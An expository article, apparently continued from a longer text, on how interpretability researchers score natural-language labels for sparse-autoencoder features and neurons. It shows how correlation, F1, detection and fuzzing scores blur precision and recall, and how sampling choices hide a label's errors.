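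In McCann's data, ten features labelled "she" come from a single layer and component, which makes them good candidates for this kind of check. Other shared labels may be harmless. For example, the "plural nouns" features come from many layers and can all fire on the same plural nouns. The label counts don't measure how much the firings overlap, so they can't be converted into recall.

The labellers' notes are better evidence that some labels are too broad. In them, the labellers describe some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra or in scientific contexts. A feature for plural nouns in algebra would satisfy the "only" claim of the label "plural nouns" but miss most plural nouns. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have notes with qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

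Ordinary scores can't detect shared labels, because they compare a label only with its own feature's activations. McCann proposes comparing similar features directly. A language model would receive one feature's label, a text on which only that feature fires and a text on which only the similar feature fires, and judge which text fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet tried this, and people wrote the labels in the study, so how often features share a machine-written label is still unmeasured.

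### Diagnosing a counterexample

It makes sense to check the test first, because a faulty test may account for the whole failure. The label comes last because rewording it can explain away any failure.

If the feature fires and the concept seems absent:

1. Check the test. Read the text without knowing whether the feature fired. If the test wrongly rejected it, as the DNA program rejected "TGG AGT", correct the test and run it again on all the texts.
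2. Check the threshold. If the activation is weak and other weak firings are often wrong, try a higher threshold, then measure recall again to see what it costs.
3. Check related features. If a feature with a similar direction is strongly active on the same token, the false firing may be interference from it. Changing the label won't fix that.
4. Check the label. If the false firings and the correct ones belong to one broader concept, widen the label and look for misses in fresh text. If they form a separate group, the feature is probably polysemantic and needs several labels. If they have nothing in common, the feature is the likely culprit.

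If the concept seems present and the feature is silent:

1. Check the test. Make sure that the text really contains the concept and isn't a lookalike, such as a hexadecimal string mistaken for base64. Also check that the model could have recognised the concept from the text up to that token.
2. Check the threshold. If it is above zero, see whether the feature was weakly active. For an SAE feature with no activation at all, compute wᵢ · x + bᵢ, the value before the encoder replaces negative numbers with zero. A value just below zero is a near miss, while a very negative one means that no reasonable threshold would help.
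3. Check related features. If another feature fires on the missed text, find out whether the boundary between the two makes sense, as with capital and lowercase letters, or is arbitrary, as with "state". Either way, the two may work better as a group. If no related feature fires, train a probe on the raw activations to see whether the model represents the concept there at all.
4. Check the label. Narrow it if the misses form a natural class, such as every "n't" contraction other than "can't", and then test the new label on fresh text for both misses and false firings. If the only label that fits is a list of exceptions, keep the original one and report the feature's recall.

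## Why a single correlation figure hides which half failed

This kind of diagnosis starts from a known error, but researchers with hundreds of thousands of labels can't look for errors one by one, so they rely on scores. The earliest automatic score, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 together with its automatic labels, is a correlation. It drops both when a feature fires without the concept and when it misses the concept, so researchers can't tell from a low value which happened. The usual choice of test texts also hides most of the misses.

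### How simulation scoring works

The method is called simulation because a language model uses the label to imitate the feature. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe OpenAI's version in detail:

1. The explainer, GPT-4, writes a label from the neuron's five strongest excerpts, each 64 tokens long.
2. The scorer, also GPT-4, receives the label and some new excerpts, but not the activations. It predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The prediction is an average of the possible values, weighted by the probability the scorer gives to each.
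3. The researchers line up the predicted and real activations and compute the correlation between them.

The correlation is Pearson's, the standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ the predicted one, and ā and s̄ their averages, then

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Multiplying every prediction by ten leaves the score unchanged, so the predictions have to match the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

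OpenAI also tried a more demanding test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call this the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. OpenAI mostly used the correlation instead, after finding that it was a reasonable proxy and that people preferred labels with high correlation scores.

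Researchers still use simulation, even though newer tests exist. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for labelling polysemantic neurons, defines its score as a single Pearson correlation.

The score partly depends on things other than the feature. Lee and colleagues selected neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, had GPT-4 label them again with OpenAI's prompt, and used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as the scorer. The average score was 0.23. Part of the drop is probably due to selection, since neurons picked for high scores tend to score lower on a second test, but a weaker scorer also makes more mistakes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) warns of an error in the other direction, that using one model as both explainer and scorer may overestimate the quality of labels.

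### Opposite failures with the same score

Even a perfect scorer would leave the main problem. Suppose it predicts 1 wherever the concept is present and 0 everywhere else, and suppose the feature's activation is also always 1 or 0. In a text of N tokens, let the concept be present on C tokens, let the feature fire on F, and let both happen on B. Pearson's formula then becomes

r = (N × B − C × F) ÷ √( C (N − C) × F (N − F) )

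If the concept and the firings are both rare, N − C and N − F are almost equal to N. If they also overlap far more than chance would produce, C × F is tiny next to N × B. What remains is

r ≈ B ÷ √(C × F) = √( B/F × B/C ) = √(precision × recall)

The invented feature from earlier, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, would therefore score √0.45, or 0.67. A feature with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75 would get the same score, because swapping the two values never changes their product.

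Suppose a concept is present on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, and two features are both labeled with that concept. One fires on 500 of the concept's tokens and nowhere else. The other fires on all 1,000 and on 1,000 other tokens.

| | Fires on half the concept's tokens and nothing else | Fires on all the concept's tokens and 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
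| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The left-column feature fully satisfies the "only" claim but misses half the concept, while the right-column feature fully satisfies the "all" claim but half its firings are false. A reviewer who skips every text on which the feature doesn't fire could safely use the right-column feature but would be badly misled by the left-column one. The correlation doesn't help that reviewer tell them apart.

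The other two summary scores in the table, F1 and intersection over union (IoU), also hide which half failed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, while the correlation is close to their geometric mean, and swapping precision and recall changes neither mean. IoU is the number of tokens where the feature is active and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order.

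A high enough correlation does show that neither precision nor recall is low, at least for yes-or-no signals. Neither can exceed 1, so if their product is r², each must be at least r². A correlation of 0.95 guarantees that both are at least about 0.90. This lower bound drops quickly as the correlation falls. It is only 0.50 for a correlation of 0.71, and 0.25 for a correlation of 0.50, which rules out very little.

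### The Arabic feature's 0.74

Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74, over 40 million tokens, between the activation of their Arabic script feature and the output of the program that recognises Arabic, thresholded at zero. They describe correlation as a joint measure of recall and precision.

They had already measured precision separately, at 0.81. If both signals were yes-or-no, recall would follow directly: 0.74² ÷ 0.81 = 0.68. But the feature's activations are graded, and strong firings count for more in the correlation than weak ones. Taking the program's thresholded output as a plain yes or no, the relation for a rare concept is

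r² ≈ precision × recall × (m² ÷ q)

Here m is the average activation on correct firings, and q is the average squared activation over all firings. The last factor is 1 if every firing is equally strong. It falls if the correct firings vary in strength and rises if the false firings are weaker than the correct ones. Both are true of the Arabic feature, so the factor could be above or below 1. Recall would be 0.75 if the factor were 0.9, and 0.61 if it were 1.1.

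The 0.74 correlation still sets a lower bound on recall. For a given set of firings, the correlation is highest when the correct firings are all equally strong and the false ones are negligibly weak, and r² then equals recall. The feature's recall on these tokens is therefore at least about 0.74², or 0.55, which is more than the handful of missed prefixes could establish.

A high correlation sets no minimum on precision. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on all 1,000 of a concept's tokens and at strength 0.1 on 9,000 unrelated ones. If any activation above zero counts as a detection, the feature gives nine false alarms for every real one, a precision of 0.1. Its correlation with the concept is still above 0.99, because the false firings are so faint.

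### What top-and-random sampling leaves out

These figures are for a correlation computed over a large random sample of text. Bricken and colleagues could use such a sample because a simple program can recognise Arabic. OpenAI could test only a few excerpts per neuron because GPT-4 had to predict every activation.

A few random excerpts are usually not enough to score an interpretation. If a feature fires at random on one token in a thousand, more than half of all samples of ten 64-token excerpts (640 tokens) will contain no firings. In those samples the real activations are all the same, so the correlation formula divides by zero and gives no score. Collecting 100 firings would take about 1,560 excerpts.

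Atkinson and Feucht explain that random excerpts alone seldom give a representative sample of a neuron's activations, and that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple label that fits all its firings. OpenAI therefore tested each label on five excerpts containing the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones, a method called top-and-random sampling. It also reported scores on random text alone, which were generally low, while the top-and-random scores were higher.

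Top-and-random sampling guarantees that the test includes firings. It does nothing to guarantee that the test includes misses. Huang and colleagues show how much this matters with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", so in a test with equal numbers of each year, the neuron's recall is 0.5. But the five strongest excerpts were chosen because they make the neuron fire, and "2001" is rare in random text. If a share p of excerpts contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

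1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For p = 0.1%, the mistaken half of the label comes up in about 0.5% of tests. In the other 99.5%, the label can get a perfect score.

The derivation uses only the random excerpts. A passage that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too, so the top excerpts would sometimes show the error, but they would not show misses that occur far from any firing.

The two invented features above, which tie at 0.71 on a uniform sample, can get different scores under this kind of sampling. Suppose the test uses the 20 tokens on which the feature fires most strongly and 20 random tokens. The feature that misses half its concept scores about 1.0, because the random tokens almost never include one it misses. The feature with 1,000 false firings scores about 0.58 if those firings are as strong as the correct ones, because about half of the 20 will be false. If the false firings are slightly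 weaker, the strongest 20 are all correct, and this feature also scores about 1.0.

A false firing lowers the score only if it is strong enough to reach the top sample, and a miss lowers it only by luck. A polysemantic feature can therefore go undetected if one of its meanings activates it more weakly. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but fires on only about 0.01% of tokens, to show that a random sample will probably contain neither. Top-and-random sampling solves that problem only if both appear among the strongest excerpts. If Socrates produces the stronger activations, the explainer and the scorer are both shown Socrates but not Los Angeles.

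Members of OpenAI's team noticed the bias towards broad labels early on. One of them, Leo Gao, found the "don't stop" neuron, and Gao and colleagues later reported that the label "stop" scores highly despite being too broad. They expect such errors to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. EleutherAI, a research group that develops automatic labelling methods, describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, which we call precision here.

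The bias is a particular concern when researchers optimize for the score. OpenAI searched for high-scoring directions in activation space by alternately labeling a direction and adjusting it to fit the scorer's predictions. In the layer it searched, these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The score would not have stopped the search from settling on a direction that responds to only a small part of what its label describes.

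Small samples also make the score unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 SAE features in each of two models, then repeated the process with a different random draw of activating examples. They calculated what share of the variation in simulation scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 would mean that each feature gets the same score every time. The shares were −0.02 and −0.05 for the two models, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next.

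In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. When the researchers kept the examples fixed and paraphrased only the labels, the share rose to 0.86 and 0.93, so the scorer was responding consistently to what the labels meant. Scores averaged over all the features were also much steadier than individual scores. A simulation score may therefore be usable for describing a whole set of features but nearly worthless for deciding whether to trust a particular one.

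### An audit of high-scoring labels

OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. It took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, the labels account for most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior". That careful wording doesn't cover the texts on which a neuron does not activate.

Huang and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 neurons from this group. The neurons' labels had an average precision of 0.50, recall of 0.64 and F1 of 0.56. If the original scores had reflected both halves of the claim, labels in the top 0.6% of the whole collection should have scored much better.

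The errors are often basic. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fires on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia that names no day. Another, labeled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", responds to "themselves" but not to "herself" in "She prepared herself for the interview". An explainer given five excerpts full of Wednesdays would have good reason to write "days of the week", and a scorer given five more would have good reason to agree.

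The labels do carry some information, however, since the average F1 was 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired them with randomly chosen neurons. They also trained a linear classifier on each label's concept, using several neurons at once. With the 16 neurons whose labels were closest to the one being tested, F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so most of the improvement comes from using more neurons and a trained classifier rather than from the labels.

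Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1, so within this group a higher score didn't mean a better label. This is limited evidence against simulation scoring, because every neuron in the group had scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score can fail to rank cases that close together. The result doesn't show whether a neuron with a score of 0.8 is better labelled than one with 0.2. But the audit does show that someone who treats the best-scoring labels as reliable detectors will be wrong much of the time, with both false positives and false negatives.

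(Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing the neurons' activations changes the model's behaviour, which is a separate question.)

### Two sanity tests for scores

The audit leaves open whether the fault lies with correlation itself or with the way OpenAI chose its test texts. Oikarinen and colleagues separated the two by testing the scores rather than the labels. They started from neurons whose correct concept is known and damaged the concept deliberately:

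- In the missing-labels test, they marked the concept as absent from a random half of the inputs that contain it. This imitates a label that is too narrow. For a neuron that fits its concept perfectly, precision falls to 0.5 and recall stays at 1.
- In the extra-labels test, they marked it as present on random further inputs until it appeared twice as common as it is. This imitates a label that is too broad. Precision stays at 1 and recall falls to 0.5.

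A sensible score should get worse in both tests. The researchers counted a drop if the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if this happened for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. They used real neurons from vision and language models, as well as simulated ideal neurons that fire at many different rates. These are the percentages of neurons for which each score fell:

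| Score (detector convention) | Label too narrow, real neurons | Label too narrow, ideal neurons | Label too broad, real neurons | Label too broad, ideal neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% | fails |
| Recall alone | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | fails |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | passes |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | passes |
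| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% | fails |

Broad labels score well because of how the inputs are sampled, not because of correlation itself. Correlation almost always penalises broad labels on a uniform sample, but with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, it often doesn't penalise a label whose concept has doubled in size.

Rarity explains most of this. For concepts present on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except precision passes the extra-labels test, because a small random sample then includes many misses. SAE features are usually far rarer than that. The test gave essentially the same results when repeated with real broader categories, which add related inputs rather than random ones ("animal" adds bears and monkeys to "pet").

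They then tested how well each score picks out the right label, using neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label. A result of 1 means every correct pairing scored higher than every incorrect one, while guessing gives about 0. Correlation on a uniform sample came first with 0.88, ahead of F1 with 0.81. Correlation on a top-and-random sample got 0.66, slightly below precision alone. Rank correlation on a top-and-random sample, which Bricken and colleagues had used to score their automatic labels, got 0.34.

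This is a good defence of correlation for ranking labels. Someone choosing among three candidate labels for a feature needs a single number that penalises both kinds of error, and correlation does this better than any alternative the researchers tried. It probably beats F1 because it uses the strength of each activation, while F1 needs a threshold, and no threshold suits every neuron.

Correlation is a fair way to compare labels because it passes both sanity tests, but it can't show which error a label has because it penalizes both equally. The tests damage a perfect label in opposite ways, producing exactly the two cases in the table of invented features. For a rare concept, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71 in both cases.

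Comparing several labels can sometimes show which half failed. If "stop" scores 0.71 for a feature and "stop after a negative" scores 0.95, the first label was evidently too broad. This works only when someone has thought of the better label. It can't work for a feature with absorbed exceptions, because no reasonable wording would raise the score, so the researcher still can't explain the 0.71.

*Beyond Top Activations*, a later study of vision models by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, shows the same limit in practice. It used correlation over the whole range of activations to compare labeling methods, and found that recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. It attributes this partly to labels that are too specific, because those methods concentrate on the strongest activations. That is a claim about precision, and the correlations alone couldn't have shown whether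 the labels were too specific or too broad.

### Patterns that yield two numbers

The obvious remedy is to report precision and recall separately. For labels in English, Gao and colleagues found that recall, which they call precision, is the more expensive of the two to measure. A scorer has to read enough ordinary text to find many places where the label predicts the feature will fire, and using GPT-4 as the scorer costs far too much.

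They gave up English instead. Their labels are short token patterns, produced by an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph:

1. Take up to 16 random examples on which the feature fires.
2. In each, cut away the beginning of the text until only the shortest ending that still activates the feature is left. The activation must stay at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each remaining token with a blank. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which any token can fill.
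4. Check whether the pattern depends on its position in the text, by adding a blank at the start.

The result is a set of patterns such as "don't stop" or "[anything] stop". An ordinary program can search millions of tokens for them using very little compute. The feature's recall is the share of pattern matches on which it fires. Its precision is the share of a fresh set of up to 16 firings that the patterns match.

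One feature in GPT-2, whose examples include texts about pranks and puns, has a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.56 in these terms. The feature almost always fires when the patterns match, but it also fires in many places they don't cover. The label is therefore too narrow, and a researcher would look for a wider one. Another feature, which fires in text full of dates and serial numbers, has a recall of 0.06 and a precision of 0.05, so its patterns are wrong.

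If both signals were yes-or-no, the first of these features would have a correlation of √(0.97 × 0.56), or 0.74. The Arabic script feature has the same correlation but a different mix of errors, with a precision of 0.81. A feature with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 would also have a correlation of 0.74, but it would need a narrower label, not the wider one that the first feature needs.

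The separate numbers also helped Gao and colleagues compare standard SAEs with their proposed TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. Precision was more than 1.5 times as high with TopK as with standard SAEs, while recall was slightly lower, at over 0.9 times the standard value. They conclude that TopK features have fewer spurious firings, which fits the design, since it removes weak activations. A combined score would have improved without showing that the gain came from the "only" half, or that the "all" half had become slightly worse.

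Token patterns can describe "don't stop", but they can't describe sarcasm or deception as English can, so a low value may only mean that the feature responds to something no token pattern can express. Patterns also treat firing as yes-or-no, which makes features that fire almost everywhere look easy to explain. Gao and colleagues propose a further measure to deal with this. They replace the SAE's activations with values predicted from the patterns and check how much worse the language model then predicts text. This measure accounts for activation strength and penalises both kinds of error, but it again combines them into one number.

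## What detection and fuzzing scores measure

Token patterns give separate figures for the two claims, but most concepts need a description in English. Detection and fuzzing keep the English label and ask the scorer for a yes or no instead of an activation at every token. This makes them cheap enough to run on many texts, including texts on which the feature does not activate. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe both tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released the code as a library called delphi. They estimate that scoring 100,000 labels on 100 texts each with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with about $3,600 for the cheaper way of running a simulation.

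Both tests can separate errors relevant to the "only" claim from errors relevant to the "all" claim, but researchers usually combine both kinds into one accuracy figure.

### Two yes-or-no tests

Detection works on whole texts:

1. Run the model over a large sample of web text (Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens) and record where each feature fires.
2. Sort the texts that activate a feature into ten equal groups, or deciles, by how strongly they activate it. Take ten texts from each decile, 100 in all.
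3. Take another 100 texts on which the feature does not fire.
4. Shuffle the texts and show them to the scorer five at a time, along with the label and a few solved examples. The scorer answers 1 if a text contains what the label describes and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Count an answer as correct if it is 1 on an activating text or 0 on a non-activating one.

Unlike detection, fuzzing marks some tokens in every text, and the scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the label. A text is marked correctly when the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires, and incorrectly when they are other tokens. One solved example in the prompt has a label about American football positions and a sentence about offensive line coaches, with only the words "about" and "men" marked. The correct answer is 0, even though the sentence is about football.

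### Which claim each error counts against

The scorer's answer serves as a proxy for whether the concept is present. A "no" on an activating text counts against the "only" claim, because the feature fired where the scorer found no concept. A "yes" on a non-activating text counts against the "all" claim, because the scorer found the concept but the feature did not fire.

Let p be the share of activating texts that get a yes, and q the share of non-activating texts that get one. If the scorer is always right, p is the feature's precision, measured on whole texts. It covers weak firings as well as strong ones, because each decile supplies the same number of texts. The other number, q, is the share of silent texts that contain the concept. Recall depends on q but isn't the same thing. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts,

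accuracy = (p + 1 − q) ÷ 2

An accuracy of 0.75 is therefore compatible with two very different labels:

| | All errors on activating texts | All errors on non-activating texts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on activating texts | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Yes on non-activating texts | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Claim that fails | "only" | "all" |

A feature that responds equally to legal text and recipes could produce the left column if its label were "legal text". The right column requires a broad label, such as "sentences in the past tense", that fits every text its feature fires on and half of all other text.

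Typical labels score close to this value. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for an SAE with 131,000 features and found a median detection score of 0.74, with half the features scoring between 0.63 and 0.85. Random labels scored 0.51. Better labellers don't seem to raise scores much, because labels that a person wrote for 100 features also had a median of 0.74. So either many features fire in ways that are hard to describe, or the scorer makes many mistakes, or both.

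### When the feature fires on one text in 10,000

Half of the texts in the test activate the feature. In ordinary text, according to Paulo and colleagues, less than 0.01% do. This makes no difference to p, but it changes what q implies about recall:

recall = p × r ÷ (p × r + q × (1 − r))

Here r is the feature's firing rate, counted in texts.

Suppose the scorer answers yes on 90% of activating texts and 5% of non-activating ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 0.925, an excellent score. Now take a million ordinary texts and a feature that fires on one in 10,000. If the scorer is right, 90 of the 100 texts it fires on contain the concept, so precision is 0.90. But 5% of the other 999,900 texts, or 49,995, also contain the concept. The feature fires on only 90 of the 50,085 texts that contain it, so recall is about 0.002. Calculating recall from the test's own counts would give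 90 ÷ 95, or 0.95.

The problem also affects less rare features. If a feature fired on one text in a hundred and the scorer gave the same answers, recall would still be only 0.15.

If the scorer makes no errors on the 100 non-activating texts, the true rate q could still be about 3%, as with 100 error-free firings. For this feature, that would mean a recall of only 0.3%, so a perfect result on the non-activating texts is compatible with a recall anywhere from 0.3% to 100%.

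To establish that recall is at least one half, a tester must show that at most 90 of the 999,900 non-activating texts contain the concept. If the tester observes no errors, this takes about 33,000 non-activating texts per feature. At the prices above, detection for 100,000 features would cost nearly $200,000 instead of $588.

Random texts are also easy to classify. If the "don't stop" neuron is labeled "stop" and that word appears in 0.5% of non-activating texts, the chance that none of 100 random ones contains it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, and the label can then get a perfect detection score. EleutherAI noted when it first published these tests in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak signal for this kind of error.

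### The scorer's own mistakes

Some of the scorer's yes answers on silent texts are wrong. If a label is "Arabic script" and the scorer finds it in 5% of a corpus that is almost entirely English, nearly all of those answers must be mistakes. As with the base64 program, a few such errors can greatly lower the recall figure for a rare concept. For example, if a feature fires on one text in 10,000 and never misses its concept, but the scorer wrongly answers yes on one silent text in 200, the feature's implied recall is only 2%.

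An implied recall of 0.2% is therefore a reason to read the non-activating texts that got a yes. With 100 non-activating texts and a q of 5%, there are only five, so this takes a few minutes. If none of them contains the concept, the "all" claim has not been refuted, though it remains largely untested.

Scores for the same labels also depend on which model does the scoring. The median detection score was 0.74 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B. The solved examples in the detection prompt may not make clear how literally the scorer should take a label. For a label about football positions, "specifically the tight end position", the answer key counts a text about a tackle and a guard as a match, but not one about a defensive end.

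*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a label that the scorer can't have taken literally. The feature fires on phrases such as "said in a statement", and its label is "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Most English passages of 31 tokens contain a prepositional phrase, so a literal reader would answer yes almost every time. But the label's detection score was 0.84, which means the scorer answered no on at least 68% of the non-activating texts, even if it answered yes on every activating one. The scorer presumably guessed the label's intended meaning. Someone who later uses the label to decide what the feature covers may guess differently.

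### Right tokens, wrong contexts

Fuzzing tests the "all" claim even less than detection does. Suppose a concept is present on one token in 1,000. A random text of 32 tokens has about a 3% chance of containing it, in which case detection could reveal a miss. In fuzzing, the scorer should answer yes only if every marked token fits the label. If the code marks two random tokens in a random text, and the concept is spread evenly, the chance that both fit is one in a million. The incorrectly marked texts therefore mainly test whether the scorer can reject random words.

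A high fuzzing score is evidence that the label fits the tokens the feature fires on. A low detection score for the same label suggests that those tokens also appear in many texts that don't activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B with a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Its label describes verbs that "link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The feature fires on "is needed" in a sentence about the software Magento, and on "is" in a remark about correct syntax. The scorer accepted both texts when those words were marked. When they weren't marked, it rejected both and accepted other texts that don't activate the feature, including one with the words "is better in the long run".

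The label is too broad. Linking verbs occur in a large share of English sentences, and the feature is inactive on most of them, so a scorer given this label can only guess which sentences activate the feature. Its guesses produce both false positives and false negatives. Under the error mapping alone, the two "no" answers would count against the "only" claim, but in the fuzzing test the same scorer agreed that the active words fit the label. The two tests should therefore be compared text by text before concluding that the feature fires where the label does not apply.

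Fuzzing can also give too high a score to a label that is vague about which tokens activate the feature. Another feature, labelled as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Simulation requires the scorer to predict which part of the address activates the feature, whereas the fuzzing examples already had that part marked.

A harder version of fuzzing marks the wrong tokens in a text that activates the feature, so the topic is still right. For each decile, EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing used seven activating texts, five with the correct tokens marked and two with random other tokens marked. The scorer almost completely failed to spot the wrongly marked texts, and the researchers suspected that the task was too hard. In Kurochkin and colleagues' test, half the texts have correct marks, a quarter are activating texts with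 wrong marks, and a quarter are non-activating texts with random marks. Fuzzing scores from papers with such different designs aren't comparable.

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described particular texts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, but this is weaker support for fuzzing than it seems. The top rating was for labels that describe "the activation of the tokens", so the raters were apparently judging texts on which the feature fires. If so, their ratings concern the "only" claim, which is the half that fuzzing tests best.

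### Labels written from the strongest examples

Because the test includes weak firings, it can measure the effect of giving the labelling model only strong ones. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's top examples with labels written from examples across its whole range. The top-example labels had slightly lower median scores, 0.72 against 0.74 on detection and 0.73 against 0.77 on fuzzing.

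Paulo and colleagues report that labels from top examples have "higher specificity, but lower sensitivity". They treat the label as the predictor, so specificity is 1 − q and sensitivity is p. If we instead treat the feature as the detector, features had lower precision under these labels, because the labels were too narrow to cover the weaker firings, and p fell most in the lowest deciles. The features also had fewer apparent misses, because a narrow label fits fewer texts where the feature doesn't fire. A test that used only top examples wouldn't have revealed the loss of precision.

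For one feature, the label written from the top examples was about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the label written from them covered these too. This broader label scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower one. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the wider sample led the labelling model to write a label about words next to prepositions and articles. That label scored 0.54 on detection, against 0.89 for the label from the top examples.

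Accuracy may be a poor guide to which kind of label to prefer, because it gives p and q equal weight. For a rare feature, recall depends far more on q. Take two invented labels for a feature that fires on one text in 10,000:

| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on activating texts (p) | 70% | 90% |
| Yes on non-activating texts (q) | 2% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.90 |
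| Implied recall | 0.35% | 0.09% |

The broad label has higher accuracy, but the feature's recall under it is only about a quarter of its recall under the narrower label. Both recall figures are very low, and both are correct only if the scorer is right.

A study of features for particular languages reports the two halves separately. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that are mostly active in a single language. They had GPT-4.1 label each one from its 40 strongest examples, then ran detection and fuzzing on 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts. Average accuracy was 0.74, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. They also treat the label as the predictor, so both names need swapping:

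| | As published | Feature as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating texts that got a yes | recall 0.64 | precision 0.64 |
| Share of yes answers that were on activating texts | precision 0.85 | recall 0.85, in a half-and-half sample |

So more than a third of the firings didn't fit the label. Andrylie and colleagues blame the use of top examples, which made the labels describe strong firings and leave out weak ones. This is very plausible because they only selected features that fired on at least 98% of the texts in their language. One English feature is labeled as firing on conversational and narrative fragments, but the English texts include passages from government reports, and the feature must fire on nearly all of those too.

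The converted recall of 0.85 would be lower in a realistic mix of texts. In a half-and-half sample, 0.64 and 0.85 imply that the scorer answered yes on about 11% of non-activating texts. If a feature fired on one text in 15, as it would if it responded to only one of 15 equally common languages, its converted recall would be about 0.29. These features fire exceptionally often, so the drop would be much larger for typical SAE features.

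The choice of activating texts also affects p. Kurochkin and colleagues test labels only on firings stronger than the feature's median, so their p is the precision at that threshold, which is usually higher than the precision at a threshold of zero.

### Close negatives

If random texts are uninformative, they can be replaced with non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones. For the label "stop", these might be texts that contain "stop" without a negative. If the scorer answers yes on them, the label is too broad.

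Ma and colleagues (2025) choose such texts by similarity. They report that these close negatives are better at refuting labels and expose biases in existing labelling methods that easier tests had missed. They also write each label as several components, so that it can describe a feature with more than one meaning, and refine it step by step by exploring a tree of alternatives.

EleutherAI tried taking close negatives from a different source: texts that activate neighbouring features, meaning those whose decoder directions are similar to that of the feature under test. This suits features that split a concept between them, because the neighbour's texts are likely to contain the cases that the feature misses. But neighbouring features often fire together, so some of the supposed negatives also activate the feature under test. The researchers had not fully solved this problem and considered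 their results preliminary. They also suggested making close negatives by editing activating texts, for example by replacing an active word with a synonym on which the feature doesn't fire.

Close negatives are good at finding misses, but the share of them that gets a yes isn't q, so it can't go straight into the formula for recall. It can still give an upper limit on recall if the tester records how the texts were chosen. Suppose the close negatives are a random sample from the 1% of silent texts most similar to the label, and 20 out of 100 contain the concept. Then at least 0.2% of all silent texts contain it. For a feature with a precision of 0.90 that fires on one text in 10,000, recall can be no more than about 4%. It may be lower, because the other 99% of silent texts may contain more misses. A random sample of all silent texts would need thousands of texts to find 20 misses at that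 rate.

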